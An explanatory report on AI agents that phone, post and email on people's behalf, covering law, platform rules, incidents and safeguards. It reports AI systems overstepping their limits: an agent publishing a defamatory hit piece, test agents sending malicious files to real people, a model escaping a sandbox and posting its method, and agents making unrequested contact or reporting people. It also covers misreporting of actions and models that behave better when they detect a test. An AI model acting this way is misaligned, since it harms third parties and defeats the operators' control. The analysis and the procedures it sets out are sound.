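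### The AI that phoned 3,000 pubs

In March 2026, Matt Cortland, an AI engineer, had a voice agent called Rachel ring more than 3,000 pubs across Ireland to ask the price of a pint of Guinness. He used the answers to build a price index, the Guinndex. According to Tech.eu's *Meet Rachel* (2026), 2,052 pubs answered and over 1,000 gave a price. The project cost about €200, or less than seven cents a call, and took a lot of Cortland's time.

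Rachel had a warm Northern Irish accent and said she was an AI if asked, but only a handful of people seemed to realize they were talking to one. Transcripts reviewed by Fortune support Cortland's account that most people didn't notice (Angelo (2026), in *A man used AI to call 3,000 Irish bartenders*). A bartender in Kilkenny offered to buy Rachel a pint if she couldn't afford one. One owner who found out afterwards thought it was a good laugh.

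Cortland removed a step in which Rachel repeated the price to check it, because it lengthened the calls and gave people time to become suspicious. An agent that says it is an AI doesn't need to skip this check to avoid detection. The current version of Rachel identifies itself as an AI at the start of every call, according to The Guinndex's *Press Kit* (2026). Since August, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design agents that tell people they are talking to an AI.

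A single call like Rachel's is a small burden, but if each answered call took one minute, pub staff spent a total of about 34 hours on them over the St Patrick's weekend. One person in Cavan left the kitchen to check the price at the bar. The public did at least get the results. If 3,000 drinkers each sent an agent to ask the same pub, its staff would have to answer the same question 3,000 times. Google's limit on repeated questions addresses this problem, and a company can go further by asking once and sharing the answer with every customer who wants it.

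### US law on artificial voices

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) unanimously ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* that these restrictions cover voices generated by AI.

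The ruling allows AI calls only with the prior express consent of the person called, except in an emergency or when an exemption applies (Squire Patton Boggs (2024)). Consent for telemarketing must be in writing. Consent is required even when a human on the line controls the artificial voice (Inside Global Tech (2024)).

The act has no minimum number of calls, so it can apply to an agent that makes just one. The kind of line matters more. The restrictions cover homes, mobile phones and emergency lines, according to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024). They therefore probably don't cover an agent's call to a heating company's office landline, but they may cover a call to a self-employed engineer's mobile. Advertising that number to customers could count as consent, though the argument is much stronger for a repair enquiry than for a sales pitch.

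People can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Damages for 3,000 unlawful calls would therefore start at $1.5 million.

The ruling is less secure than it was in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the act. A judge could still easily decide that a synthetic voice is "artificial", but a defendant can now argue that it isn't.

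In 2024, the FCC also proposed requiring AI callers to identify themselves as AI during the call. That rule was still unsettled in 2026, according to *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules*, a guide by CallSphere, which sells voice agents. SignalWire, another vendor, points out that artificial-voice calls already have to identify the caller and give a callback contact. State laws on bots can also require disclosure of the AI, particularly in sales calls to consumers.

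### Recording the call

Priya needs a record of what the agent agreed to, but the employee may not want to be recorded. US federal law allows recording if one party to the call consents. California and several other states generally require everyone's consent to record a confidential call. An agent that phones across state lines should follow the stricter rule, because a mobile phone's location may be unknown.

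The agent can disclose that it is an AI and ask to record in the same opening: "I'm an AI agent calling for Priya Shah. I'd like to record this so she can check what we agree. Is that all right?" If the employee refuses, the software should stop storing the audio and the transcript. Speech recognition still has to process the employee's words for the agent to reply, so it would be false to say that nothing is listening. The agent can then email a short summary of the appointment so that both sides have a record.

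Organizations should also be careful about publishing what people say on calls. Rachel's calls produced funny quotations, and the Guinndex put some in a press release. In August 2026 it edited them to remove references to identifiable staff.

### Cloned voices

Software can imitate a person's voice from a recording. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters got automated calls in which a voice like President Biden's urged them not to vote. The FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter to a company involved and issued its ruling on AI voices days later (Cooley's *FCC* (2024)).

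The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. The fine was for falsifying the caller ID, so it didn't depend on the new ruling. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges.

Nobody had permission to use Biden's voice, but a cloned voice can mislead people even when its owner has agreed to its use. If Priya let her agent speak in her voice, the heating firm would think she was calling. Her mother would be even more certain, because families recognize each other by voice. An agent that phones relatives should therefore use a voice that clearly isn't the user's and say in its first sentence who asked it to call.

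## Running public social media accounts

An agent can write about someone in public without addressing them, so that person may never hear of it, whereas someone who gets a call from an agent can ask who is speaking and hang up.

Several controls that work for email don't work for public posts. An allowlist can't restrict who reads a post, and a stop list prevents an agent from writing to a person but not from writing about them. Mistakes are also harder to catch, because a stranger who reads a false claim about an engineer, for example, has no reason to check it. Even if the claim is corrected, copies may spread without the correction.

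### Three kinds of account

Suppose a heating firm wants software to help run its social media account. It has three options:

- **A scheduled bot** posts from a fixed source at set times, such as a frost warning whenever the forecast drops below zero. Most of its errors come from bad data.
- **A drafting agent** writes posts for the firm's account, and a member of staff decides which to publish.
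- **A self-directed agent** chooses its own posts, and decides whom to answer and when. The firm may first read a post at the same time as the public.

On X, the same permission lets software publish a frost warning or an accusation, so a firm that wants to allow only the first has to enforce that limit itself.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh online after he rejected its proposal for a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had written up this task for beginners to learn from. According to Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a post on its own blog that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long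 and included invented facts.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment in fixing bugs in scientific software. They said they had told it to blog often so they could follow its work without getting messages. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they didn't order the attack or read it before it appeared. They later told the agent to act more professionally, and left it running for six days after the attack.

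The operator had put the agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. This setup didn't protect the people the agent wrote about.

A text file called SOUL.md set the agent's personality, with instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down". It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. It also didn't require the agent to ask before publishing something about a person. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

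Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His activity data shows that the post appeared 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of round-the-clock activity. That makes a human author unlikely, but the operator could have sent an instruction during those hours, and no outsider has seen the full exchange between the operator and the agent.

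About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. This is an informal estimate by Shambaugh, whom the agent had attacked. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

### How much of Moltbook did people direct?

Researchers have also used timing to study Moltbook, a discussion site for agents that opened in late January 2026. Its agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity, and screenshots spread around the world. By 29 March the site reported about 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). The same paper notes that Moltbook doesn't verify whether an account belongs to an agent. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the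 site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the gaps between an account's posts to look for signs of human involvement. Moltbook agents typically wake every few hours, look at the site and decide whether to post. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's gaps by their average. An account whose gaps average four hours and typically vary by half an hour scores about 0.13, while one that posts in bursts between long silences can score above 1. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was running by itself, and a score above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it.

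Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

The 54.8% is a share of accounts, not of posts, and irregular timing doesn't prove that a person wrote the words. Some further evidence came from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The quick return shows that these owners were paying attention, but it doesn't show what they told their agents to write.

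Posting at regular intervals doesn't rule out human direction. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, tone and posting rules. An owner could fill such a file with propaganda and let the agent post it every four hours. People also bypassed the site's agent verification to run spam campaigns.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI openly operates on X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI first responded by removing posts and starting to block hate speech before Grok published it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

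Later that week, xAI apologized and blamed a code update that was "upstream" of the bot and independent of the underlying language model. The update was active for 16 hours, according to the statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that the update introduced "deprecated code", which made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports that one instruction told Grok it was not afraid to offend "politically correct" people.

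xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that they now told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company's explanation may be accurate, but it doesn't make the failure any less xAI's own, because xAI controlled the instructions as well as the model. A few lines of new instructions can change a public account as much as a new model does, and they need testing too.

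An agent that replies to strangers has to read their posts. The weakness xAI described in Grok resembles prompt injection, though many of the users may not have been trying to instruct it.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Reddit's r/changemyview is a forum of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. An author whose view shifts awards the comment a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. Their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), sets out the method:

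1. A model selected posts that it could answer without recent knowledge.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system. The generic version saw only the post. The personalized version also got the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The community version used a model trained on comments that had won deltas.
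3. The system wrote 16 replies, and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content. A semi-automated account then posted it, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community AI | 9% | 5–14% |
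| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalized version also outperformed about 99% of the forum's regular commenters, so careless comments by occasional visitors don't explain its lead. But it did barely better than the generic version, which makes profiling users look pointless as well as intrusive. The analysis covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts the system commented on, because it excludes posts that were later deleted. A delta is also a weak measure of persuasion, since it doesn't show whether the author still held the new view a week later.

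The accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That rate, just under 8%, is lower than the one in the table, presumably because the comment total includes follow-ups.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had finished. They said in a statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), that the forum bans undisclosed AI, that they would have refused permission, and that nobody had consented to the profiling. They also objected to the invented identities, which included a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some of the comments' persuasiveness may therefore have come from false life stories.

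A researcher read each of these comments before it was posted, and evidently didn't count a false identity as harm. Reviewers need specific rules, and one should be that an agent never claims a personal experience.

The researchers argued that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without posting anything there. Such a test can't show whether the person who wrote a post would change their mind, but it avoids deceiving them.

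The university's ethics committee had warned that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice wasn't binding (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit banned the accounts. The university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with communities beforehand (Research Live, *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

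### How much influence can such accounts have?

AI can be very persuasive in a long private conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the AI shifted people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

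The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Posts and replies on social networks are usually short, so an agent's public account may lose most of this advantage. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

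Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a slower approach with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their views moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. The difference suggests that persuasion depends heavily on sustained attention to the argument, which a public account rarely gets.

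Both studies used private chats, but OpenAI has provided evidence from a real social media campaign. In October 2026, it banned accounts linked to an Iranian influence operation. The operation's AI-written comments appeared to draw little attention, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI can only describe campaigns it has caught, so a more successful one may have gone unnoticed.

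Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion working outside studies. Simon (2026) also thinks turning persuasive ability into real influence may be hard, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Their case is convincing for public opinion as a whole, where an account first has to find an audience.

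The attack on Shambaugh could harm him without moving any opinion poll, if a prospective employer read it and believed it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that people could barely tell which persuaders had made things up. An operator therefore can't rely on the audience to check facts.

### What the platforms require

The table summarizes the platforms' published rules as of 2025. Platforms change these rules often, so an operator should read the current version before starting an account.

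| Platform | Label | Who must be behind the account | Unsolicited replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Bots using its API must say that they are bots; an "Automated" profile label is available | The bot must say who is responsible for it | Banned if automated; AI reply bots need X's prior approval |
| Reddit | Each community can require disclosure or ban bots | No real name needed | Site-wide spam rules, plus each community's own |
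| Bluesky | Operators can label an account as a bot | No real name needed | A bot may interact only with people who have tagged it |
| Meta | AI labels for some realistic images, video and audio, but not ordinary text | A Facebook profile must belong to a real person; firms use pages | Spam rules; automation generally needs permission |
| LinkedIn | No category for bot members | A profile must belong to a real person | Bans unauthorized automated comments and messages |

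Bluesky has the clearest rule on replies, and under it the heating firm could run a labelled bot that answers customers when they tag it. On LinkedIn, an agent that used a browser to comment from an employee's profile would break the rules, even if its comments were helpful. On any platform, the law can also require the firm to disclose that it is using AI.

Limits on replies protect the people an account addresses, but not those it writes about without tagging them. They also wouldn't have stopped MJ Rathbun from publishing on its own blog.

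### Who answers for defamation?

Defamation law covers false statements that damage a person's reputation. The details differ between countries, but the statement generally has to make a factual claim about someone readers can identify and reach at least one other person. "The engineer charged me for a part he never fitted" is a factual claim, while "The engineer was unfriendly" is closer to opinion, which the law protects more strongly. Likewise, the accusation that Shambaugh was prejudiced might count as opinion, but invented details about what he did might not.

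Nobody can sue an agent, so a court has to look at the people and companies around it. Courts have decided few cases about AI-written statements, and the positions below are only the likely ones:

| Who | Likely position |
|---|---|
| The operator | The most obvious defendant, having set up the account and let it publish |
| A user who approved the post | Responsible for it, as if they had written it |
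| The company that made the model | Harder to hold liable if it had no part in running the account |
| The platform | In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually protects it from liability for other people's posts |

Not having read an agent's defamatory post is a poor defence for its operator. In the United States, a private person suing for defamation usually has to prove at least negligence, and telling an agent to answer its critics without asking for approval could be good evidence of that. A public figure must instead prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, which is difficult if no human knew what the agent would write. In England, the claimant doesn't generally have to prove that the main publisher was at fault, but must show serious harm to their reputation.

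xAI made Grok, ran its account, and now owns the platform it posts on. Section 230 protects a platform from liability for information that somebody else provides, but xAI would struggle to argue that somebody else provided Grok's posts.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT made up an accusation that he had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT warned that it could be wrong and the journalist who saw the claim hadn't believed it. That reasoning protects an operator less when its agent posts in public, because readers may see the accusation without any warning.

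A claimant also needs someone to sue, but MJ Rathbun's operator never gave a name, and a court order to identify an anonymous author can be slow and expensive. The technology site Ars Technica also harmed Shambaugh by publishing quotations that an AI tool had made up, but it admitted the error, and the reporter apologized. Shambaugh contrasts the two cases and calls for rules that would make it possible to trace agents to their operators.

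### A procedure for a public account

The heating firm could let an agent run its account under the following rules.

The firm should state in the agent's profile that an AI writes the posts, name itself as the owner, and give a contact address that a person reads. The agent should have its own account, separate from any employee's.

**2. Decide what needs review.** The agent may publish alone only when software can check the content against a reliable source.

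| Post without review | A person approves first | A person writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | Prices and offers | Criticism of anyone |
| Frost warnings from the weather service | Advice on gas or carbon monoxide | Replies to legal threats |
| Links to the firm's existing guides | Anything about politics, religion or a news event | Apologies and condolences |
| | Any identifiable person, even in praise | |

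Software can hold for review every post that contains a name, an account handle or a photograph. It will miss descriptions such as "the engineer who came to Mill Street on Tuesday", so a second model should check whether readers could identify someone from the post. The person reviewing a factual claim should see the evidence for it as well as the text.

**3. Reply limits.** The agent answers only people who tag the firm, and it hands the conversation over to staff after two replies. It doesn't answer other bots. A separate check examines each reply before it is posted, because the message being answered may contain abuse or a prompt injection.

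A cap on replies matters most when something goes wrong. An account that posts 20 replies an hour would post 320 bad ones during a fault that lasted 16 hours, as Grok's did. A cap of 30 replies in any 24 hours would limit the number to 30.

**4. The agent can't edit its own instructions.** It can only suggest changes to the file that sets its personality. Staff test each change on a set of old customer messages, including hostile ones, with posting switched off.

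**5. The account should have a stop switch outside the agent.** Asking a faulty agent to stop itself may not work. One action should cancel the agent's access to the account and empty the queue of waiting posts. At least two staff members should be able to use the switch from a phone, including at weekends. It should also trigger automatically after a few blocked posts in an hour or a sudden rise in complaints. Staff should test it before launch.

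**6. Public corrections.** If the agent posts the wrong opening time, the firm can reply to the post with the right one. The firm should delete a false accusation, because new readers will otherwise keep finding it. Before deleting it, staff save a copy in case of a dispute. They then post a correction explaining what was false, repeating no more of it than necessary, and ask any large accounts that shared the original to share the correction too. A member of staff should also contact the accused person directly, since they may not have seen the agent's post.

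## Handling messages that nobody asked the agent to send

Priya asks her agent to "sort out the boiler". The agent reads in the lease that the landlord is responsible for repairs, gets no answer from him for two days, and emails the local council to complain about him. Nobody hijacked the agent, and the email is accurate and polite. But Priya never asked for a complaint, and her landlord now thinks she reported him.

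There are three likely explanations, and each needs a different fix:

| What went wrong | In the boiler case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read an instruction too broadly | It took "sort out" to include complaining to the authorities | Saying whom it may contact |
| It pursued the goal past its limits | The landlord's silence blocked the repair, so it looked for another way to get one | Telling it when to stop and report that it is stuck |
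| It made a moral judgement | It decided that the landlord was breaking the law and that somebody should know | Telling it to bring such concerns to Priya |

The email would look the same in all three cases, so Priya would have to read the record of the agent's steps to find out which case it was.

### Instructions read too broadly

Many employees at OpenAI have connected ChatGPT to Slack. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in August, the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that people really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help with a task, even if they would happily do the same work for the coworker. Someone who tells an agent to finish a report hasn't clearly told it to ask colleagues for help, and may not know that it did.

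A model can also reason its way into reading a request too broadly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which a user asked the model to "clean up the batch". A later reminder required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn for any deletion, and limited earlier approvals to the action approved. The model decided in its private reasoning that the earlier request was enough authorization, and it deleted all 120 jobs. An agent that reasoned the same way would treat "sort out the boiler" as permission to write to the council.

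An unapproved message can be harmless and still show that a control failed, and the next one might not be harmless. *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), an unsigned post on The AI Downside, a blog critical of AI, quotes the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, who tested an invite-only assistant called Instinct. She called the email it sent on her behalf "innocuous".

Sometimes the software around the model is at fault. The OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, describes a flaw that let ChatGPT send iMessages without the user's approval, although OpenAI's plugin is meant to ask by default. It helps to check whether the software should have held a message before asking why the model sent it.

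### The email to the FBI

In September 2026, screenshots from a Reddit discussion appeared to show ChatGPT telling a user that it had searched their connected Gmail account and emailed the FBI. The podcaster Katie Miller shared them on X on 20 September, and her post got more than 8.2 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026).

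The screenshots circulated, but it hasn't been established that the email exists. IBTimes UK called the screenshots unverified and said there was no independent evidence that ChatGPT had sent the message. ChatGPT's apparent confession doesn't prove that it sent the email, because models sometimes describe things they haven't done. When Anthropic reviewed Opus 5's behaviour in training, for example, it found cases in which the model had made up the output of programs it never ran. The user could provide much better evidence by showing the message in Gmail's "Sent" folder, with its full headers.

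Free Press Journal's *Podcaster Katie Miller Vilified ChatGPT For Nine Months* reports that Miller also held up to $1 million of stock in xAI, which makes Grok, a competitor to ChatGPT. She denied being paid for her posts and said they reflected her own views. Neither her shares nor the size of her audience determines whether the screenshots are accurate.

Even if the email is real, nobody can say which of the three explanations fits without seeing its text and the conversation that led to it.

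### Goals pursued past their limits

The agent that emailed Schneier while trying to turn $4.75 into $10 listed its rules in the message. The rules barred it from borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents, defeating identity checks, or claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. As Schneier reproduces them, they don't mention writing to strangers, so the agent could have followed them all and still emailed thousands of people. A list of permitted recipients is safer than a list of forbidden methods, because an operator can't think of every method in advance.

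In April 2026, Anthropic described a test in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was told to escape from a sandbox and find a way to message the researcher running the test. It succeeded, and the researcher got an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

The most serious known case came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, after giving them internet access and switching off their safety filters. Agents took 19 actions outside the task, across 10 of the runs, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). One agent sent messages and harmful files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding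 tools, to run malicious code. The institute said it had never seen this before. In the same incident, an agent also used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept a harmful change to a software project, but the volunteer refused.

Seventeen of the 19 actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies don't sell either model in the form the institute tested, and the institute saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The figure of 10 runs out of 122 is therefore not an estimate of how often an ordinary email agent would do this. But the recipients were real and, like the people AI Village's agents wrote to, had no say in being involved.

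The institute attributed what happened partly to a hard task and persistent agents. Setup errors in some runs also led agents to conclude that there was no legitimate way to finish, and the institute hadn't built monitoring to watch the tests as they happened. An operator can address these problems by telling the agent that "I couldn't do it" is an acceptable result, checking that the task is possible, and holding outgoing messages for review.

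A later article, Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026), covers an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry with an agent called Cass. The headline suggests a different motive, but "to save itself" is an interpretation. An agent may protect its own operation simply because it can't finish its task otherwise.

### An experiment on protecting a goal

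Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested what a model does when it can keep its goal only by causing harm. They combined 14 goals with 18 kinds of harm to make 252 conflicts, and put 94 of these into simulated mailboxes. The agent could take the harmful action by calling a tool or could decline the task. They ran each version of the mailbox 1,880 times:

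| What the agent had to work out | Runs ending in the harmful action |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the messages were open, and the prompt said that only the harmful action would protect the goal | 45.3% |
| Which action would protect the goal | 25.4% |
| Which action would protect the goal, after finding the relevant messages | 2.8% |

In 84% of those runs, the agent neither took the harmful action nor declined. It took the action in 2.8%, or roughly one in six of the remaining runs. An agent that was better at searching a mailbox might therefore do more harm, although it might also refuse more often. The 2.8% is a rough figure, because another model classified the runs, and a researcher who checked 30 of them agreed with it on only 25.

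When given a scenario with all the facts, the model chose the harmful action 73.8% of the time if it had to make a tool call, compared with 47.8% if it described its next step in a sentence. Asking a model what it would do may therefore understate how often it acts harmfully when it has tools. Developers should test agents with realistic tools that don't actually send anything.

The model was more willing to cause harm when it rated the goal as more important, and less willing when it rated the harm as more severe. This might be a reason not to tell an agent that a task matters more than anything else, but the study didn't test that kind of wording.

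All the results come from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a small and old model by late 2026, and they cover many kinds of harm besides unwanted messages. The percentages won't apply to current agents. The comparison between describing an action and taking it is easier and more worthwhile to repeat on a new model.

### Models that reported wrongdoing in tests

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 made this behaviour widely known. In simulated workplaces where the model had command-line access and instructions such as "take initiative", it often reacted to evidence of serious wrongdoing by locking the users responsible out of systems or emailing the media and law enforcement. In one example, it reported falsified drug-trial data to US regulators. Anthropic said earlier models had done this too, but less readily.

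The tests used invented situations and instructions that encouraged bold action, so they showed what the model could do, but not how often it would do it in an office. But "take initiative" is an ordinary instruction for an agent, and someone who writes it probably has routine work in mind, such as following up on overdue invoices.

Anthropic now routinely measures this behaviour. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, it had two other models test the new one in about 3,200 simulated investigations and a model score the results. Two of the scores cover unrequested contact. "Whistleblowing" means leaking information unprompted to expose wrongdoing, and "unsanctioned third-party contact" means messaging others on the user's behalf without approval. Opus 5 did better than or about as well as Anthropic's other recent models on both.

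The scores are good for comparing models but don't show how often models behave badly in real use. Anthropic chose many of the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and says the absolute values are often hard to interpret. The model may also behave better in tests. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked Opus 5 to tell real transcripts from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time, although it rarely mentioned that it might be in a test unless asked.

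### Should an agent ever report wrongdoing unasked?

The case for reporting is clearest when somebody's life is at risk. In May 2026, the FBI told police in Palm Beach County, Florida, that OpenAI had contacted it about a user who had repeatedly told ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend, according to Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) notes that police arrested the man.

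A broader argument is that a dishonest company has fewer witnesses to fear if agents take over its employees' work and never report anything. Companies have always had to worry that an employee who sees a crime will report it.

The main argument against letting agents report crimes unasked is false alarms. Suppose agents read a million mailboxes, 100 of which contain evidence of a serious crime. They recognize 90 of those and wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest. They would then send 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones, so 92% of the people they accused would be innocent. For half of the reports to be correct, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall to about 0.009%. These numbers are invented, but the same problem will arise with any accusation that is rarely true.

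A supporter could reply that police accept many useless tips to prevent one murder. That argument is fair for threats to life, but much weaker for a suspicious expense claim.

An agent also sees only part of the context. The incriminating email might be a joke, a chapter of a novel or an exercise for auditors. Somebody who wanted to hurt Priya could also email her an invented confession to get her agent to report it.

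Lawyers, doctors and journalists handle confidential evidence of wrongdoing as part of their work, and they couldn't use an agent that might send it to the police without being asked. Other users would have to be careful what they wrote in their own email.

When an agent reports someone by mistake, the accused person suffers most of the harm. Suppose Priya's agent notices that the heating engineer's gas registration number isn't on the official register, and reports him. If he mistyped one digit, he may lose work while the regulator investigates. He can't ask the agent what it saw or sue it. Telling Priya instead would protect her just as quickly, because she can ask the engineer for his card and refuse to let him touch the boiler until he shows it.

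In the Florida case, OpenAI made the report, not an agent acting alone. Storyboard18 describes the company's process: automated systems flag a chat, people review it, and OpenAI may alert the authorities if the reviewers think the danger is immediate. With such a review, most of the 1,000 false alarms would take up some of a reviewer's time but wouldn't lead to an investigation of an innocent person. Human review doesn't solve the problem of confidentiality, and critics still object that private chats aren't private.

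Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle, once other options have run out. But it tells Claude to basically rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no system for handling such reports.

It seems right that an agent that can send messages should not report suspected wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization. It can still tell the user what it has found and refuse to continue. At a company, it can use an internal reporting line if the operator has set one up, which matters most when the user is the suspect. An operator can also approve emergency contact in advance, for example by letting an elderly person's agent call an ambulance after a fall.

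The rule means that some victims who could have been warned won't be. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no company to review anything and no internal reporting line. In that case, an agent that follows the rule will refuse to help but warn nobody.

### What to do after an unwanted send

Suppose Priya discovers the complaint to the council an hour after her agent sent it.

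**1. Stopping the agent.** Priya should disconnect the agent in her Google account instead of asking it to stop, log it out of any browser it uses, and cancel scheduled tasks and messages waiting to be sent. She should keep its history to find out what went wrong. Then she should check that the disconnection worked. The AI Downside reports that Instinct was still showing one tester's inbox hours after the tester revoked its access.

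**2. List every recipient from the platforms' logs.** Priya should start with the "Sent" folder, then check calendar invitations, shared files, comments, posts and the phone's call log. An agent that can edit a mailbox can move sent messages to the trash, so she should look there too. In an organization, an administrator can search the mail system's delivery records, which the agent normally can't change.

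The agent's summary can help the user find messages nobody asked it to send, but it shouldn't be treated as a complete list. Opus 5 once used a command that its instructions prohibited and didn't tell the user. In training, it often did more than the user had asked. Anthropic had the transcripts read in full and found that the model had disclosed the additions every time, but sometimes only partly. A partial disclosure could mention one unwanted email and omit a second that the user also needs to know about.

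Even the operator's own search may miss something. In September 2026, OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying organizations whose systems they might have affected. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce then found new details in traces on the open web. Some of the activity Transluce found wasn't clearly OpenAI's. Priya should assume her list is incomplete if a recipient gets in touch about a message that isn't on it.

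**3. Correcting it promptly.** Priya can reply to the council in the same thread: "An AI agent sent this complaint from my account without my approval. I haven't decided whether to complain, so please don't act on it." The council may have to look into it anyway. She shouldn't call the complaint false, because the landlord may be breaking the law. She should also tell the landlord, who may otherwise hear about the complaint from the council first.

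A report to the police needs more care. If it might be true, the user should get legal advice before trying to withdraw it, but can tell the police straight away that no person checked it before the agent sent it.

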